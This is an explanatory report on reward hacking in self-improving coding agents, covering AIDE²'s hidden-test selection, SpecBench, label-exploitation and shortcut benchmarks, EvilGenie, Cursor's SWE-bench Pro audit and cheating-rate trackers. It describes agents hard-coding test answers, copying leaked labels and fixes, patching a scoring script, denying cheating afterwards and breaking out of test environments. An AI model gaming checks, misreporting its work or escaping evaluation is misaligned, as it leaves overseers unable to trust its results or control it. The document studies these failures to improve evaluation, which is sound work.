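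The time threshold has to suit the task. Scaling Intelligence Lab found dozens of KernelBench problems that took only microseconds on an H100, and enlarged them because kernel launch time was hiding real differences in speed. A rule that rejected every run that short would have excluded legitimate kernels.

Google also advises using fixed random seeds, the numbers that determine which random inputs a test uses. This makes scores repeatable, but a candidate that can predict the inputs can prepare for them. The evaluator can prevent this and keep scores repeatable by choosing an unpredictable seed once a round's candidates are final, using it for all of them, and saving it for later checks.

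### Gaming that isolation doesn't prevent

Even a perfect sandbox can't correct a weak test. In the summer of 2026, GPU MODE, a community of GPU programmers, held a competition for fast QR factorization, which splits a matrix into two with special forms. The winning kernel was 107 times faster than the baseline, which used NVIDIA's routine. In *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI*, Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues (2026) retested the top five entries on 1,050 cases from the competition's own input generator, with the same accuracy checker. The winner failed 155 cases and the fifth-placed entry failed 357, while the baseline passed them all.

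All five entries had passed every check in the competition. Four contained special code for the kinds of matrix that the generator produces. One inspects four matrices in a batch and, if they match an expected pattern, processes only 768 of their 1,024 columns. None of this code needs access to the evaluator, so moving the scoring to another process would not stop it.

A sandbox can also contain the answers. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) found that the containers in Hyperagents hid the tests and reference solutions for one type of coding task but left copies in the project's history. In early runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found and used them. The original Darwin Gödel Machine had the same flaw. Roesner and Kohno removed the history and reported the problem to the Hyperagents team, which confirmed it. Network access creates a similar risk. Hamin and Edelman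 explain that the agents that fetched newer code in CAISI's tests were online so that they could install the software their tasks needed. Installing that software beforehand and then closing the connection would prevent agents from fetching newer code.

The tasks can also mislead an agent that rewrites itself. Roesner and Kohno gave three such systems coding tasks that an agent could pass only by turning off the check that a website is genuine. That made sense for the test servers but would be dangerous on the open web. The agents ran in containers and couldn't see the tests while they worked. Even so, one of the systems, Hyperagents, added a general instruction to turn the check off. Both agents it produced wrote unsafe code in all 30 attempts at ordinary tasks that gave no reason to turn off the check. Agents that had evolved on a safe version of the original tasks never did.

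The attack worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine only after the researchers changed the prompt that asks for general improvements. But once an agent had adopted the unsafe behavior, it was hard to remove. Further rounds on safe tasks had no effect in any of the three systems, and neither did a general security benchmark. Tasks written to penalize the unsafe code helped, but only Hyperagents deleted the instruction entirely.

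## How does a loop use tests the agent cannot see?

Even in a sealed sandbox, an agent can fit its work to whatever scores it receives. Hidden tests limit this because the agent works from one score and the loop uses a separate, hidden score to decide what to keep. Weco AI used this split in AIDE², a system that rewrites an AI research agent. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* reported in September 2026 that the rewritten agent beat the original on four outside benchmarks. However, the model that rewrites the agent sees the private grades, so the hidden tests constrain that model much less.

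### Two loops and two scores

AIDE² has an inner loop, in which an agent works on research tasks, and an outer loop, which rewrites that agent. In the inner loop, the agent starts with a program and a measurable goal, such as training a more accurate model. It edits the program, runs it, reads the public score and edits again until it has spent a fixed dollar budget, which covers the language model's tokens and the cost of running the programs. The agent then submits one solution of its choice, and only this solution receives a private score.

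In the outer loop, a second agent reads the earlier versions and their grades and proposes a rewrite of the best one so far. The loop runs the rewritten agent on the same tasks and calculates its grade:

g(a) = (1/T) Σ r_priv(x̂_t)

Here *a* is the agent and *T* is the number of tasks. For each task *t*, x̂_t is the solution the agent submits, and r_priv is that solution's score on the task's hidden data. The grade is the average private score over all tasks. In practice, the researchers run each task several times and average the results. A rewrite replaces the current agent only if it gets a higher grade.

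Suppose there are three tasks, the current agent has a grade of 0.73, and the outer loop tries two rewrites. Rewrite A makes many small changes and always submits the program with the best public score. Rewrite B prefers simpler programs.

| Task | A, public | A, private | B, public | B, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train an image classifier | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Pack boxes into trucks | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
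| Improve a chatbot's prompts | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

A gate that used public scores would choose A by a wide margin. A's private grade is lower than the current agent's, so the loop rejects A and keeps B. A's solution to the packing task is better, but the loop compares agents by their average scores.

The split also removes the incentive to tamper with the public score. In AIDE², part of the agent's own code extracts the public score from each program's output. An agent that inflated this number would mislead its own search and gain nothing when the loop graded its final solution. The outer loop may rewrite how the agent searches, what it remembers and which solution it submits, but it may not change the rule that decides which agents to keep.

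### The eight-day run

The starting agent was a simplified version of AIDE, Weco's earlier agent for machine-learning tasks. Weco's production agent, which its staff had developed over two years, served as both the outer agent and the human-built baseline. The outer agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7, and the agents it rewrote ran on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash, because grading a candidate costs far more than proposing one. The tasks were machine learning, combinatorial problems like those in programming contests, and improving other agents' harnesses.

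Over eight days, the loop produced 99 rewrites of the original agent, some too buggy to grade. It accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The best agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for the human-built agent.

Much of the redesign changed how the agent spends its budget. The starting agent nearly always built on its highest-scoring program, so most of its attempts descended from a single draft. The agent from step 85 divides its attempts among five strategies, such as cautious edits and aggressive rewrites. Every five steps, it also tries to improve its best program with a different strategy. It replaces the full history in its prompts with a short summary. By the end of a run, this made the prompts about 7 times shorter on one outside benchmark and about 50 times shorter on two others. Shorter prompts cost less, leaving money for more attempts.

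The rejected rewrites are the most direct evidence that the split affected selection. Across this run and two others, about a quarter of the graded rewrites that lost had beaten the current agent on the public score, so a loop that selected on public scores might have kept them. But some of the rejected rewrites lost by only 0.004 to 0.007, which the researchers consider small compared with the variation between runs, so the loop may have discarded a few real improvements.

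Noise can also make a useless rewrite look good. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, calculated that a loop that accepted every proposal with a new record score would accept an average of 4.2 out of 99 if none was better than the original and their scores differed only by independent random errors. AIDE² accepted seven in its main run, and two and four in the other runs. Under the same assumptions, a loop would accept seven or more useless proposals about one time in nine, so the number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence of progress.

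The size of the gain is also hard to interpret without knowing how noisy the scores are. In Chen and colleagues' model, chance alone would raise the best score by about 2.5 standard deviations, so random errors with a standard deviation of 0.03 would be enough to produce the whole rise from 0.703 to 0.778.

### What the outer agent learns

The inner agent never sees the private scores, but the outer agent reads them as grades, so for the outer agent they work like public scores. The loop also uses them for selection, so repeated selection can still fit the agents to the hidden data.

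The outer agent may also learn more than the grades. Its reviewer, the part that examines results, explores evaluation files over several steps before the next rewrite. The inner agent's reviewer makes only one call to a language model and reads only the output of the program it has just run.

The private grade therefore measures less than the headline figures suggest. It can show whether an agent's solutions work on data the agent didn't see, but not whether the rewrites help on tasks that played no part in choosing them. Weco's researchers call these first-order and second-order generalization. To test the second, they ran the agents on four outside benchmarks that had no influence on the loop.

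### Four outside benchmarks

Besides ALE-Bench, the researchers used MLE-Bench, which consists of machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle, and FML-Bench, in which agents improve real research code. The tasks in all three are similar to those in the loop, but none are the same. In the fourth test, based on WeatherBench 2, agents improve the core of a physics-based weather model, a task unlike any in the loop. Higher scores are better, and the ± figures are standard errors.

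| Benchmark | Starting agent | Step 47 | Step 85 | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench, contest performance | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench, percentile from 0 to 1 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench, % improvement | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2, gain in forecast skill | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

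The step-85 agent beat the starting agent by several standard errors on the first three benchmarks. Selection for lucky scores can't explain these gains, because no one used these benchmarks to choose the agent.

Its lead over the human-built agent is less certain. The lead is large on ALE-Bench, but only about one standard error on MLE-Bench and much less than one on FML-Bench. The impressive-looking weather result comes from one task with three runs per agent. Both rewritten agents found the same kind of change to the model's numerical methods in every run. The starting agent and the human-built agent each found a comparable solution in at most one of three runs, so their averages are very uncertain.

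The last two accepted rewrites, at steps 63 and 85, raised the private grade again but clearly helped only on ALE-Bench. On MLE-Bench and the weather task, the step-47 agent scored slightly higher than its successor. The researchers expect some unevenness because the grade averages over very different tasks. The same pattern would appear if the later gains were partly noise, and the benchmark scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

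The gains carried over to other language models, except that the rewrites made no clear difference with Claude Fable 5 on MLE-Bench. The researchers tested the starting agent and the step-85 agent with three models, on a budget of $20 per run. On ALE-Bench, the step-85 agent scored 1858 with Gemini 3 Flash, while the starting agent scored 1796 with Fable 5, a much stronger model.

### False gains on GPU kernels

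The researchers also tested whether selecting on private scores had changed how often the agents gamed a public one. They used GPU kernels, which the loop's tasks had not included. As in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, they compared each kernel's speed when run by itself, which the agent saw, with its effect on training a whole model.

The test covered 38 pairs of a kernel and a training program, and averaged the speeds over three runs. A pair counted as gaming if the kernel, when run alone, was more than 1.02 times as fast as the original, but then either crashed during training or kept less than half of its speedup. The gaming rate was 55% for the starting agent, 39% for the step-47 agent, 32% for the step-85 agent and 39% for the human-built agent.

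With 38 pairs, these percentages correspond to 21, 15, 12 and 15 cases. The fall from 21 to 12 suggests a real change, although some pairs may share a kernel and so tend to succeed or fail together. The final agent's advantage over the human-built one is only three pairs, and the figures have changed by about that much between versions of the study. According to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), a summary of Weco's July announcement, the rate fell from 63% to 34%, with 42% for the human-built agent. If the July test also used 38 pairs, the starting agent's count has since dropped from 24 to 21.

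Under this definition, an agent that never made a kernel more than 2% faster would have a gaming rate of zero, so a lower rate could mean more honest speedups or just fewer speedups. The runs also lasted only 20 steps each, whereas false gains in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* became more common over 100 steps.

The researchers don't claim to know which rewrites lowered the rate, but the step-85 agent has several features that might have helped. Every prompt for writing code includes a reminder that a hidden test will score the solution and an instruction to prefer approaches likely to work on new data. The prompts don't reveal what the hidden test contains. The agent also prompts the model to try again if it produces almost no code.

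A third feature was meant to stop the agent from choosing a program with a lucky high score. It penalized each candidate by its distance from the median score of the best few. When the researchers replayed the rule on the outside benchmark runs, they found that it had never changed the agent's choice, because the penalty left the candidates in the same order. The outer loop had kept an ineffective safeguard, which can easily happen when a gate accepts several changes together based on one overall grade.

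### The repaired scoring script

One accepted change affected the scoring itself. A task in the loop had a faulty private scoring script that crashed on all test cases if a solution failed one of them. The step-85 agent includes a patch that stops a single failure from ruining the whole evaluation. The agent described the patch as "a narrow, low-risk intervention targeting a verified failure mode".

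The patch is part of the agent's code, while the published algorithm calculates the private score in a separate function after the agent has finished. Neither the paper nor its appendix explains how a change to the agent could repair that function. There are at least two possible routes, with very different consequences:

- The patch may have changed the solutions that the agent hands in, so that a difficult case produced a wrong answer instead of an error. The scoring script would then have remained out of reach, and the agent would simply have learned to avoid its bug.
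- The agent's code may have shared files or a running process with the scoring script, and the patch may have changed how the script behaved. A different patch could then have used the same access to mark failed cases as passed.

The patch is described as a fix to the evaluation rather than the agent, which fits the second route better but doesn't prove it. On either route, the outer agent needed information about the crash. It probably got it from the evaluation files, which would mean that the private side was returning more than a single number.

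The researchers say that AIDE² repaired the broken evaluation rather than exploiting it. But the bug could only lower an agent's score, so there was little to exploit, and repairing it was the way to get a higher grade.

The repair also complicates the comparison of grades. If preventing a crash raised one task's score from 0 to 0.6 in a set of 12 tasks, for example, the average would rise by 0.05, two-thirds of the improvement in the whole run. The true effect could be much smaller, and it isn't clear at which step the patch first appeared. The human-built agent's grade of 0.749 may also have been lowered by crashes that the patch would have prevented. It would have been cleaner for the outer agent to report the bug and leave the repair to the engineers. The outside benchmarks don't have this problem, because the faulty script belonged to one of the loop's own tasks.

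### Few runs and a familiar baseline

Grades in AIDE² are noisy because the inner agent's search takes a different path each time and the scoring of its solutions can also vary. If a lucky grade gets a poor rewrite accepted, later rewrites build on it and must also beat its inflated grade.

Repeating the whole loop would show how much this matters, but it is expensive. Weco completed three runs of the main experiment but took agents from only one of them, the run with the most accepted rewrites, to test on the outside benchmarks, so it is unclear how much a typical run would improve scores on those benchmarks. Of 90 studies of self-improving systems that Chen and colleagues examined, 60% tested the result on tasks that had played no part in selection, but only 22% did so for two or more full runs. In a smaller sample that people checked by hand, the shares were 45% and 14%.

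The small number of runs also limited Weco's test of whether a rewritten agent is better at rewriting agents. The researchers used the step-47 agent to run the outer loop in three runs of 50 steps, and the human-built agent in three more. All six runs started with the step-47 agent as the one to improve. The average final grade was 0.780 in the runs led by the step-47 agent and 0.782 in those led by the human-built agent. The runs led by the step-47 agent got close to their final grade in about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the others, but the researchers call the result inconclusive because the runs varied so much. They compared the two groups only on the private grade, not on outside benchmarks.

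Weco has a commercial interest in these results. Its staff built the starting agent, the outer loop and the human-built agent used as the main comparison. That agent is a reasonable choice because it scored higher than six other research agents on FML-Bench, but its lead over the best of them was small compared with the variation between runs. The six also did not include the agent that FML-Bench's creators introduced. On ALE-Bench, where the rewritten agent's lead is clearest, the human-built agent scored no better than the simplified version of it that the loop started from.

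## How much gaming do hidden tests prevent or reveal?

Hidden tests can prevent gaming or reveal it. AIDE² uses them for selection, so gaming the public score gives no advantage. Researchers also use them to detect gaming. They let an agent work toward a public score, then check whether its score on the hidden tests rose too. A set of tests can work well for one purpose and poorly for the other.

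In one run from SpecBench, a benchmark that Zhao and colleagues released in May 2026, an agent had to write a C compiler. It first wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and submitted a program that only looked up the stored results. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The lookup table was selected because the search ranked submissions by their scores on the visible tests. Ranking them by their scores on the hidden tests would have selected the real compiler instead.

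### What the gap between two scores measures

SpecBench has 30 tasks, in which agents build whole programs from a written specification. The reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines for a small data parser to about 110,000 for an operating system kernel. The visible tests mostly check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine them. In the database task, for example, the visible tests cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test may need all three in one query. The researchers define

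gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

About 2,000 experiments used three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and the open-source OpenCode with several other models. Nearly all the visible scores were close to the maximum, but the hidden scores varied widely. For Claude Code, the gap between visible and hidden scores was 43 to 48 points under each of three search methods. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings they widened it.

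Larger programs had larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeded, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution (the abstract gives 28). The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Length predicts the gap only roughly (R² = 0.21), because some small programs have features that interact in difficult ways and some large ones divide neatly into parts.

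Zhao and colleagues count any positive gap as reward hacking, but they found few deliberate exploits like the lookup table. More often, an agent wrote each feature separately and the features didn't work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, partly because its grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a joined table. An honest but careless programmer could make the same mistake, so the gap measures how far the visible score overstates the program's quality, whatever the reason.

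The researchers' comparison with another compiler supports this reading. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that 186,000-line compiler under human supervision and without using SpecBench, so it couldn't have gamed SpecBench's visible tests. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests but 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all of the 14.5-point gap came from invalid programs that the compiler accepted when it should have rejected them. The hidden set has 61 tests with such programs, while the visible set checks ordinary features such as arithmetic and functions. The compiler's developers had relied on a well-known test suite that contains only valid programs, so their score didn't measure whether the compiler rejected invalid ones.

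Hiding tests can also deprive an honest agent of useful feedback. When the researchers added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9. That task has only 11 hidden tests, so each is worth about nine points, but a smaller gap is plausible because the agent could now see what it was getting wrong. On the C compiler, however, the same change widened the gap by 25 points, and it made little difference on several other tasks. Extra visible tests seem to help when the agent can fix a problem but doesn't know about it.

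### When the visible answers are the shortcut

Some agents can read the test answers in a file, so they don't need to infer anything from the visible tests. *Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, April 2026) studied this with 34 machine-learning tasks based on Kaggle competitions. Each workspace contained training data and a public test set with its labels, while the private test set stayed hidden. After each of up to 30 rounds, a simulated user reported the public score and demanded a better one. The researchers ran 13 models three times on each task, 1,326 runs in all, and had GPT-5.4 judge whether the code exploited the public labels.

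The abstract gives 403 exploitative runs, while the conclusion gives 462. The lower figure, about 30% of runs, fits the breakdown by model better. The reported rates for the GPT and Claude models imply about 388 exploitative runs in total, and the remaining models rarely exploited the labels.

The four GPT models exploited the labels behind the public score in 61.0% of runs, and the five Claude models did so in 27.3%. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, at 97.1%, while one Llama model never did it. GPT models nearly always copied the labels into their predictions, whereas Claude models more often trained on them, which is less direct. The Claude models' public scores also overstated their private scores by less than the GPT models' did.

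In a pilot study on census data, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each completed five runs. All ten reached 100% accuracy on the public set but averaged only about 81% on the private set, a gap that is easy to spot. The gap was even clearer in the main study, on a task about locating historical Japanese characters. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a program that converted the public labels into predictions, and it scored 1.00 on the public set and 0.00 on the private set.

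Copying doesn't always leave such a large gap between public and private scores. On a task about rewriting Russian text in its spoken form, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a program that used the answers whenever they were present, which scored 1.00 on the public test and 0.97 on the private one. In another run, with an explicit ban on using the labels, the model wrote an ordinary program that scored 0.97 on both. The copying program used an ordinary method when the answers were missing, so its private score matched the ordinary program's, and the three-point gap between its own scores could easily be normal overfitting.

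This is a reasonable result for selection, because copying doesn't raise the private score. But copying doesn't lower it either, so a loop that selected on the private score could keep the copying code along with a useful change, and a later agent might inherit it. Someone would have to read the program or add a separate check to remove the code.

In the Kaggle tasks, better models exploited the labels more often, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between private performance and exploitation rate after five rounds. In SpecBench, stronger models had smaller gaps. The two results are compatible because the benchmarks reward different abilities. A weak model gets a large gap in SpecBench by failing to make features work together, but in the Kaggle tasks it may never think of using the labels, or may fail to write working code that uses them.

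The user's tone and instructions also affected how often models exploited the labels. Chen and colleagues tested four models on three tasks, with one run for each combination. With mild encouragement, 3 of the 12 runs exploited the labels by round five. With insistent demands, 9 did. With insults, only 5 did, but those prompts also had the worst private performance. In a separate comparison, all 12 runs exploited the labels under the standard prompt, 9 did when the prompt described the labels as held-out test data, and only 1 did when it explicitly banned using them for training, tuning or prediction.

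### Shortcuts in the training data

That last result suggests a clear rule may be enough, but *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller effect when the shortcut was harder to describe. The shortcut was in the relationship between the training data and the public test data. Agents could not edit the evaluator, and the instructions always forbade using the public test labels except through the evaluator.

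In one of the three types of task, each row of data belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device. The value to predict is

y = β·x + b + noise

where *x* is the row's 50 features, β is a fixed set of weights and *b* is an offset that belongs to the entity and has nothing to do with the features. Each entity has four rows in the training data and one in the public test. An agent can learn β honestly, which explains about 40% of the variation. It can also average the four known values for an entity, which captures the offset and explains up to about twice as much. The hidden test contains only new entities, so averaging is useless there.

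In the second type of task, the training data contains near-copies of the public test rows with identical answers. In the third, the answers are coin flips, so an agent can beat 50% accuracy only by luck or by fitting its predictions to the public labels.

Seven agents each attempted 180 tasks. In half of the tasks, the prompt warned them not to keep any improvement that seemed to depend on leakage, duplicates, overlapping entities or similar shortcuts. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, judged the final solutions, and the table gives the average of their verdicts.

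| Agent | Gaming without the warning | Gaming with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All agents | 60.2% | 54.0% |

Kimi's low rate is misleading because more than half of its runs recorded no experiments. Among the runs that did, its rate was 46.8%. The warning clearly helped GPT-5.4 and probably helped Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the changes for the other agents could be due to chance. In a smaller follow-up, the researchers also asked agents to mark each experiment as valid or invalid. Agents gamed the task in 56.3% of runs with at least one recorded experiment, compared with 55.6% without this step.

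The figures without the warning probably overstate gaming. Using an entity's past values is a standard and sensible method if future data will contain the same entities, and the basic instructions were only to achieve the lowest error. Gaming is harder to excuse in the runs with the warning, which named overlapping entities and duplicates. In 59% of the 681 runs that both judges counted as gaming, the agent either identified the specific shortcut or questioned whether its method was valid, though most of these agents presented the shortcut as a success.

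The hidden test separated the runs that the judges counted as gaming from the rest well. On the tasks that measure prediction error, the median increase in error from the public test to the hidden one was 1.005 for the first group and 0.012 for the second. The judges had seen the hidden scores, so this isn't independent confirmation. A detector would also need a threshold, because about 70% of the runs not counted as gaming did worse on the hidden test too, though most only slightly.

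The hidden test worked here because its designers knew about the shortcut and removed it. If they had taken a random sample of rows from the same entities, the shortcut would have raised the private score as well, and a loop that selected agents on that score would have kept the ones that were gaming. Keeping such a test secret wouldn't help, because an agent can exploit an overlap between the training and test data without seeing the test.

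### Why hidden tests can add little to a model judge

Hidden tests were less effective at detecting gaming in *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025). The researchers took 154 difficult programming-contest problems and gave agents full access to a folder with the problem, the visible tests and the script that ran them. They held back 30% of the tests for each problem, up to ten. Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro each tried every problem.

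Hidden tests can reveal gaming, but honest attempts can fail them too. Fourteen programs passed the visible tests and failed a hidden one. Seven of them contained answers written in for particular tests or some other outright hack. Three used what the researchers call a heuristic, which works for many inputs but doesn't solve the problem. The other four were honest attempts, of which three were too slow for a large hidden case and one missed an unusual input.

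The hidden tests also missed some gaming. Three of Claude's heuristics on ordinary problems passed every visible and hidden test. In other cases, Claude hard-coded the answers to a few tests but failed other visible ones, so comparing its visible and hidden scores didn't reveal the gaming.

The researchers also showed each program and problem statement to a model judge. On the 145 problems with sound tests, GPT-5 as judge caught every hack that human reviewers confirmed in the Codex and Claude programs, and it raised one false alarm. A judge that reads the code can tell stored answers from a slow but general algorithm, whatever the program's score. The hidden test added little to the judge's findings because it returns only a pass or a fail.

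This comparison had only 12 confirmed hacks for measuring the judges. Reviewers mainly checked programs that an automated method had already flagged, so they could have missed hacks that fooled every method. Contest programs are also short, and Gabor and colleagues point out that ImpossibleBench, a benchmark from the same period, found model judges much less accurate on changes to real software projects than on contest problems.

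The same results look better if the hidden tests are used for selection. The four honest programs were wrong or too slow, so a loop should reject them, and a hack that fails the visible tests would not be selected. The serious failures are wrong programs that pass every test. The reviewers found three of these on the problems with sound tests, all of them heuristics. The only outright hack that passed was a Gemini run that had edited the test script, and its solution was correct anyway.

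Those three heuristics passed because the tests were too weak. One heuristic in the study tried every possibility for small inputs and printed 0 for large ones, on the assumption that most large inputs had that answer. Hiding more tests of the same kind wouldn't catch such a program. The hidden set would need large inputs with other answers, chosen by someone who had thought about how a wrong program might pass.

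Tests can also be wrong. For nine of the 154 problems, they contradicted the problem statement or accepted only one of several valid answers. Codex hard-coded answers on four of the nine, Claude on three and Gemini on two. One such program from each agent passed all the tests, including the hidden ones.

ImpossibleBench deliberately creates contradictions like these. It changes the tests for existing coding problems so that no honest solution can pass, then counts every pass as gaming, which removes the need for hidden tests or a judge. Gabor and colleagues report that it found gaming rates of about 0% for GPT-5 and 5% for Claude Sonnet 4 on contest problems in a full agent setup, much lower than on their own nine flawed problems. They suggest that agents may be more willing to write in a valid but arbitrary answer than a false one. A pass can also mean that the agent corrected a faulty test.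 ImpossibleBench's instructions forbid this, but it might be right in ordinary software work.

### When the answers are available elsewhere

Hidden tests also miss copied answers. In July 2026, Cursor, a company that sells an AI coding tool, checked for this on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of bugs from real software projects. Cursor's report, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain), describes how a language model was used to review 731 records of Claude Opus 4.8 at work, without information about which attempts had passed. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as ones where Opus had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out.

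Opus found the fix on the public web in 57% of all attempts and in the project's stored history in 9%. One agent in the audit found a copy of the benchmark online, including its hidden tests and official solutions. Another obtained the hidden test files and wrote the exact error message they required into its code.

Cursor then reran the benchmark with the history removed and network access limited to an approved list of sites for installing software, restoring the history only for scoring. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. On a second benchmark, which covers several programming languages, Opus 4.8 fell 9.1 points, Composer 2.5 fell 7.5, and GPT-5.5 at its highest tested setting fell 3.4.

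Opus 4.8 copied fixes far more often than its drop in score suggests. If 63% of its successes came from retrieved fixes, those accounted for about 55 of its original 87 points, but closing the sources lowered its score by only 14 points. Opus could apparently have solved most of the bugs whose fixes it copied without help, so copying inflated its score less than the 63% figure suggests.

These measurements come from Cursor, a vendor with an interest in the conclusion because it promotes its own benchmark, built from private code, though it also reported that its own model had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro. Jain doesn't report how often the auditing model was wrong. Agents tried to retrieve answers more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping, so the amount of copying depended on the prompt. Cursor also used older copies of the tasks, from before the benchmark's maintainers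 removed later versions of the code from the project histories.

### How often current models cheat

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2025 or early 2026. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published cheating rates for five somewhat newer models. The agents had to break into simulated computer systems and find a secret string of characters. The Institute counted going outside the task or breaking its rules as cheating. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which cheated or tried to in 67 of 475 attempts.

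Common methods of cheating included searching the web for published solutions, attacking systems that weren't part of the task, and probing the evaluation software for leaked answers. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that most of the models would not admit to cheating when the researchers asked them afterwards. Reading the models' written reasoning didn't expose every case either.

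The newest models from some companies do much better. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* for 20 models on ordinary tasks with opportunities to cheat. The tracker gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. The rates below are from the tracker and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on it.

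| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest cheating rates. The difference between developers is large, but a single table of current models can't show how much any one developer has improved. The lowest rates may also reflect very few incidents. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, so 0.8% could mean only one or a handful of runs.

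Gray Swan defines cheating broadly, to include both tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one example, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether GPT-6.2 Astra would build a program that passes separate feature tests but fails when the features are combined.

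The same model can cheat at very different rates on different tests. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of attempts in the UK Institute's tests, gamed 50.0% of BaitBench tasks and exploited the public labels in 97.1% of runs under pressure from a simulated user. These tests differed in how easy the shortcut was to find, how clearly the rules forbade it and how many chances the agent had to use it. A self-improvement loop gives an agent many chances to cheat and constant pressure to raise its score, so an agent that rarely cheats on ordinary tasks may cheat more often in a loop.

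Models may also behave differently if they suspect a test. Jain describes an agent that couldn't reproduce an old bug in a widely used program because the installed copy already contained the fix. The agent inferred that someone had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution. Recognizing an old problem led to more cheating in that case, but a model that expects to be checked might cheat less than it would in ordinary work, and a low cheating rate would then be partly an effect of the test.

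An agent's expectation of hidden tests matters less when a loop uses the tests to select candidates than when it uses them to detect gaming. If the loop scores every candidate on hidden tests, an agent that expects them has a good reason to write general solutions. But some agents that expected a hidden check have tried to learn how it works or what the answers are, including OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026.

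## How fast does a hidden test set wear out?

Scores on a hidden test set become less reliable with use, even if no agent ever sees the tasks, because the proposer learns something from each accepted change about what does well on those tasks. How quickly this happens depends on the number of tasks, the number of candidates, and how much the proposer learns from each result.

### The best of many equal candidates

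Luck alone can raise the private score, as in the earlier example of fifty equally good candidates. If every candidate has a true pass rate of 50%, individual scores on 100 hidden tasks scatter around 50% with a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05

or 5 percentage points. Among 100 independent scores that follow a bell curve, the highest lies on average about 2.5 standard errors above the mean. Among 1,000, it lies about 3.2 above.

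| Candidates tried | Best score on 100 tasks | Best score on 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 62.5% | 56.3% |
| 1,000 | 66.2% | 58.1% |

Quadrupling the number of tasks halves the false gain, while trying ten times as many candidates adds less than 4 points to it. In the earlier example, where a coding agent goes from solving 40 tasks to solving 55, luck could produce the whole rise if the loop tried about 500 candidates that were no better than the first.

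This calculation treats the candidates' errors as independent. Rewrites of one agent tend to solve the same tasks, so their scores are correlated and the best score exceeds the others by less. But the calculation also ignores feedback, which can make the false gain much larger.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how repeated scoring can wear out a hidden test set. It describes an attack on machine-learning competitions in which entrants submit labels and a public leaderboard shows their scores. The attacker submits many sets of random yes-or-no labels, keeps every set that scores above 50%, and combines them by taking the majority vote for each label. With 4,000 hidden labels and 1,000 random submissions, the best single submission would score about 52.6%, but the majority vote would score about 61%. On any other labels, it would still score 50%. A search that combines features of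 its high-scoring candidates works in a similar way, even if nobody intends it to.

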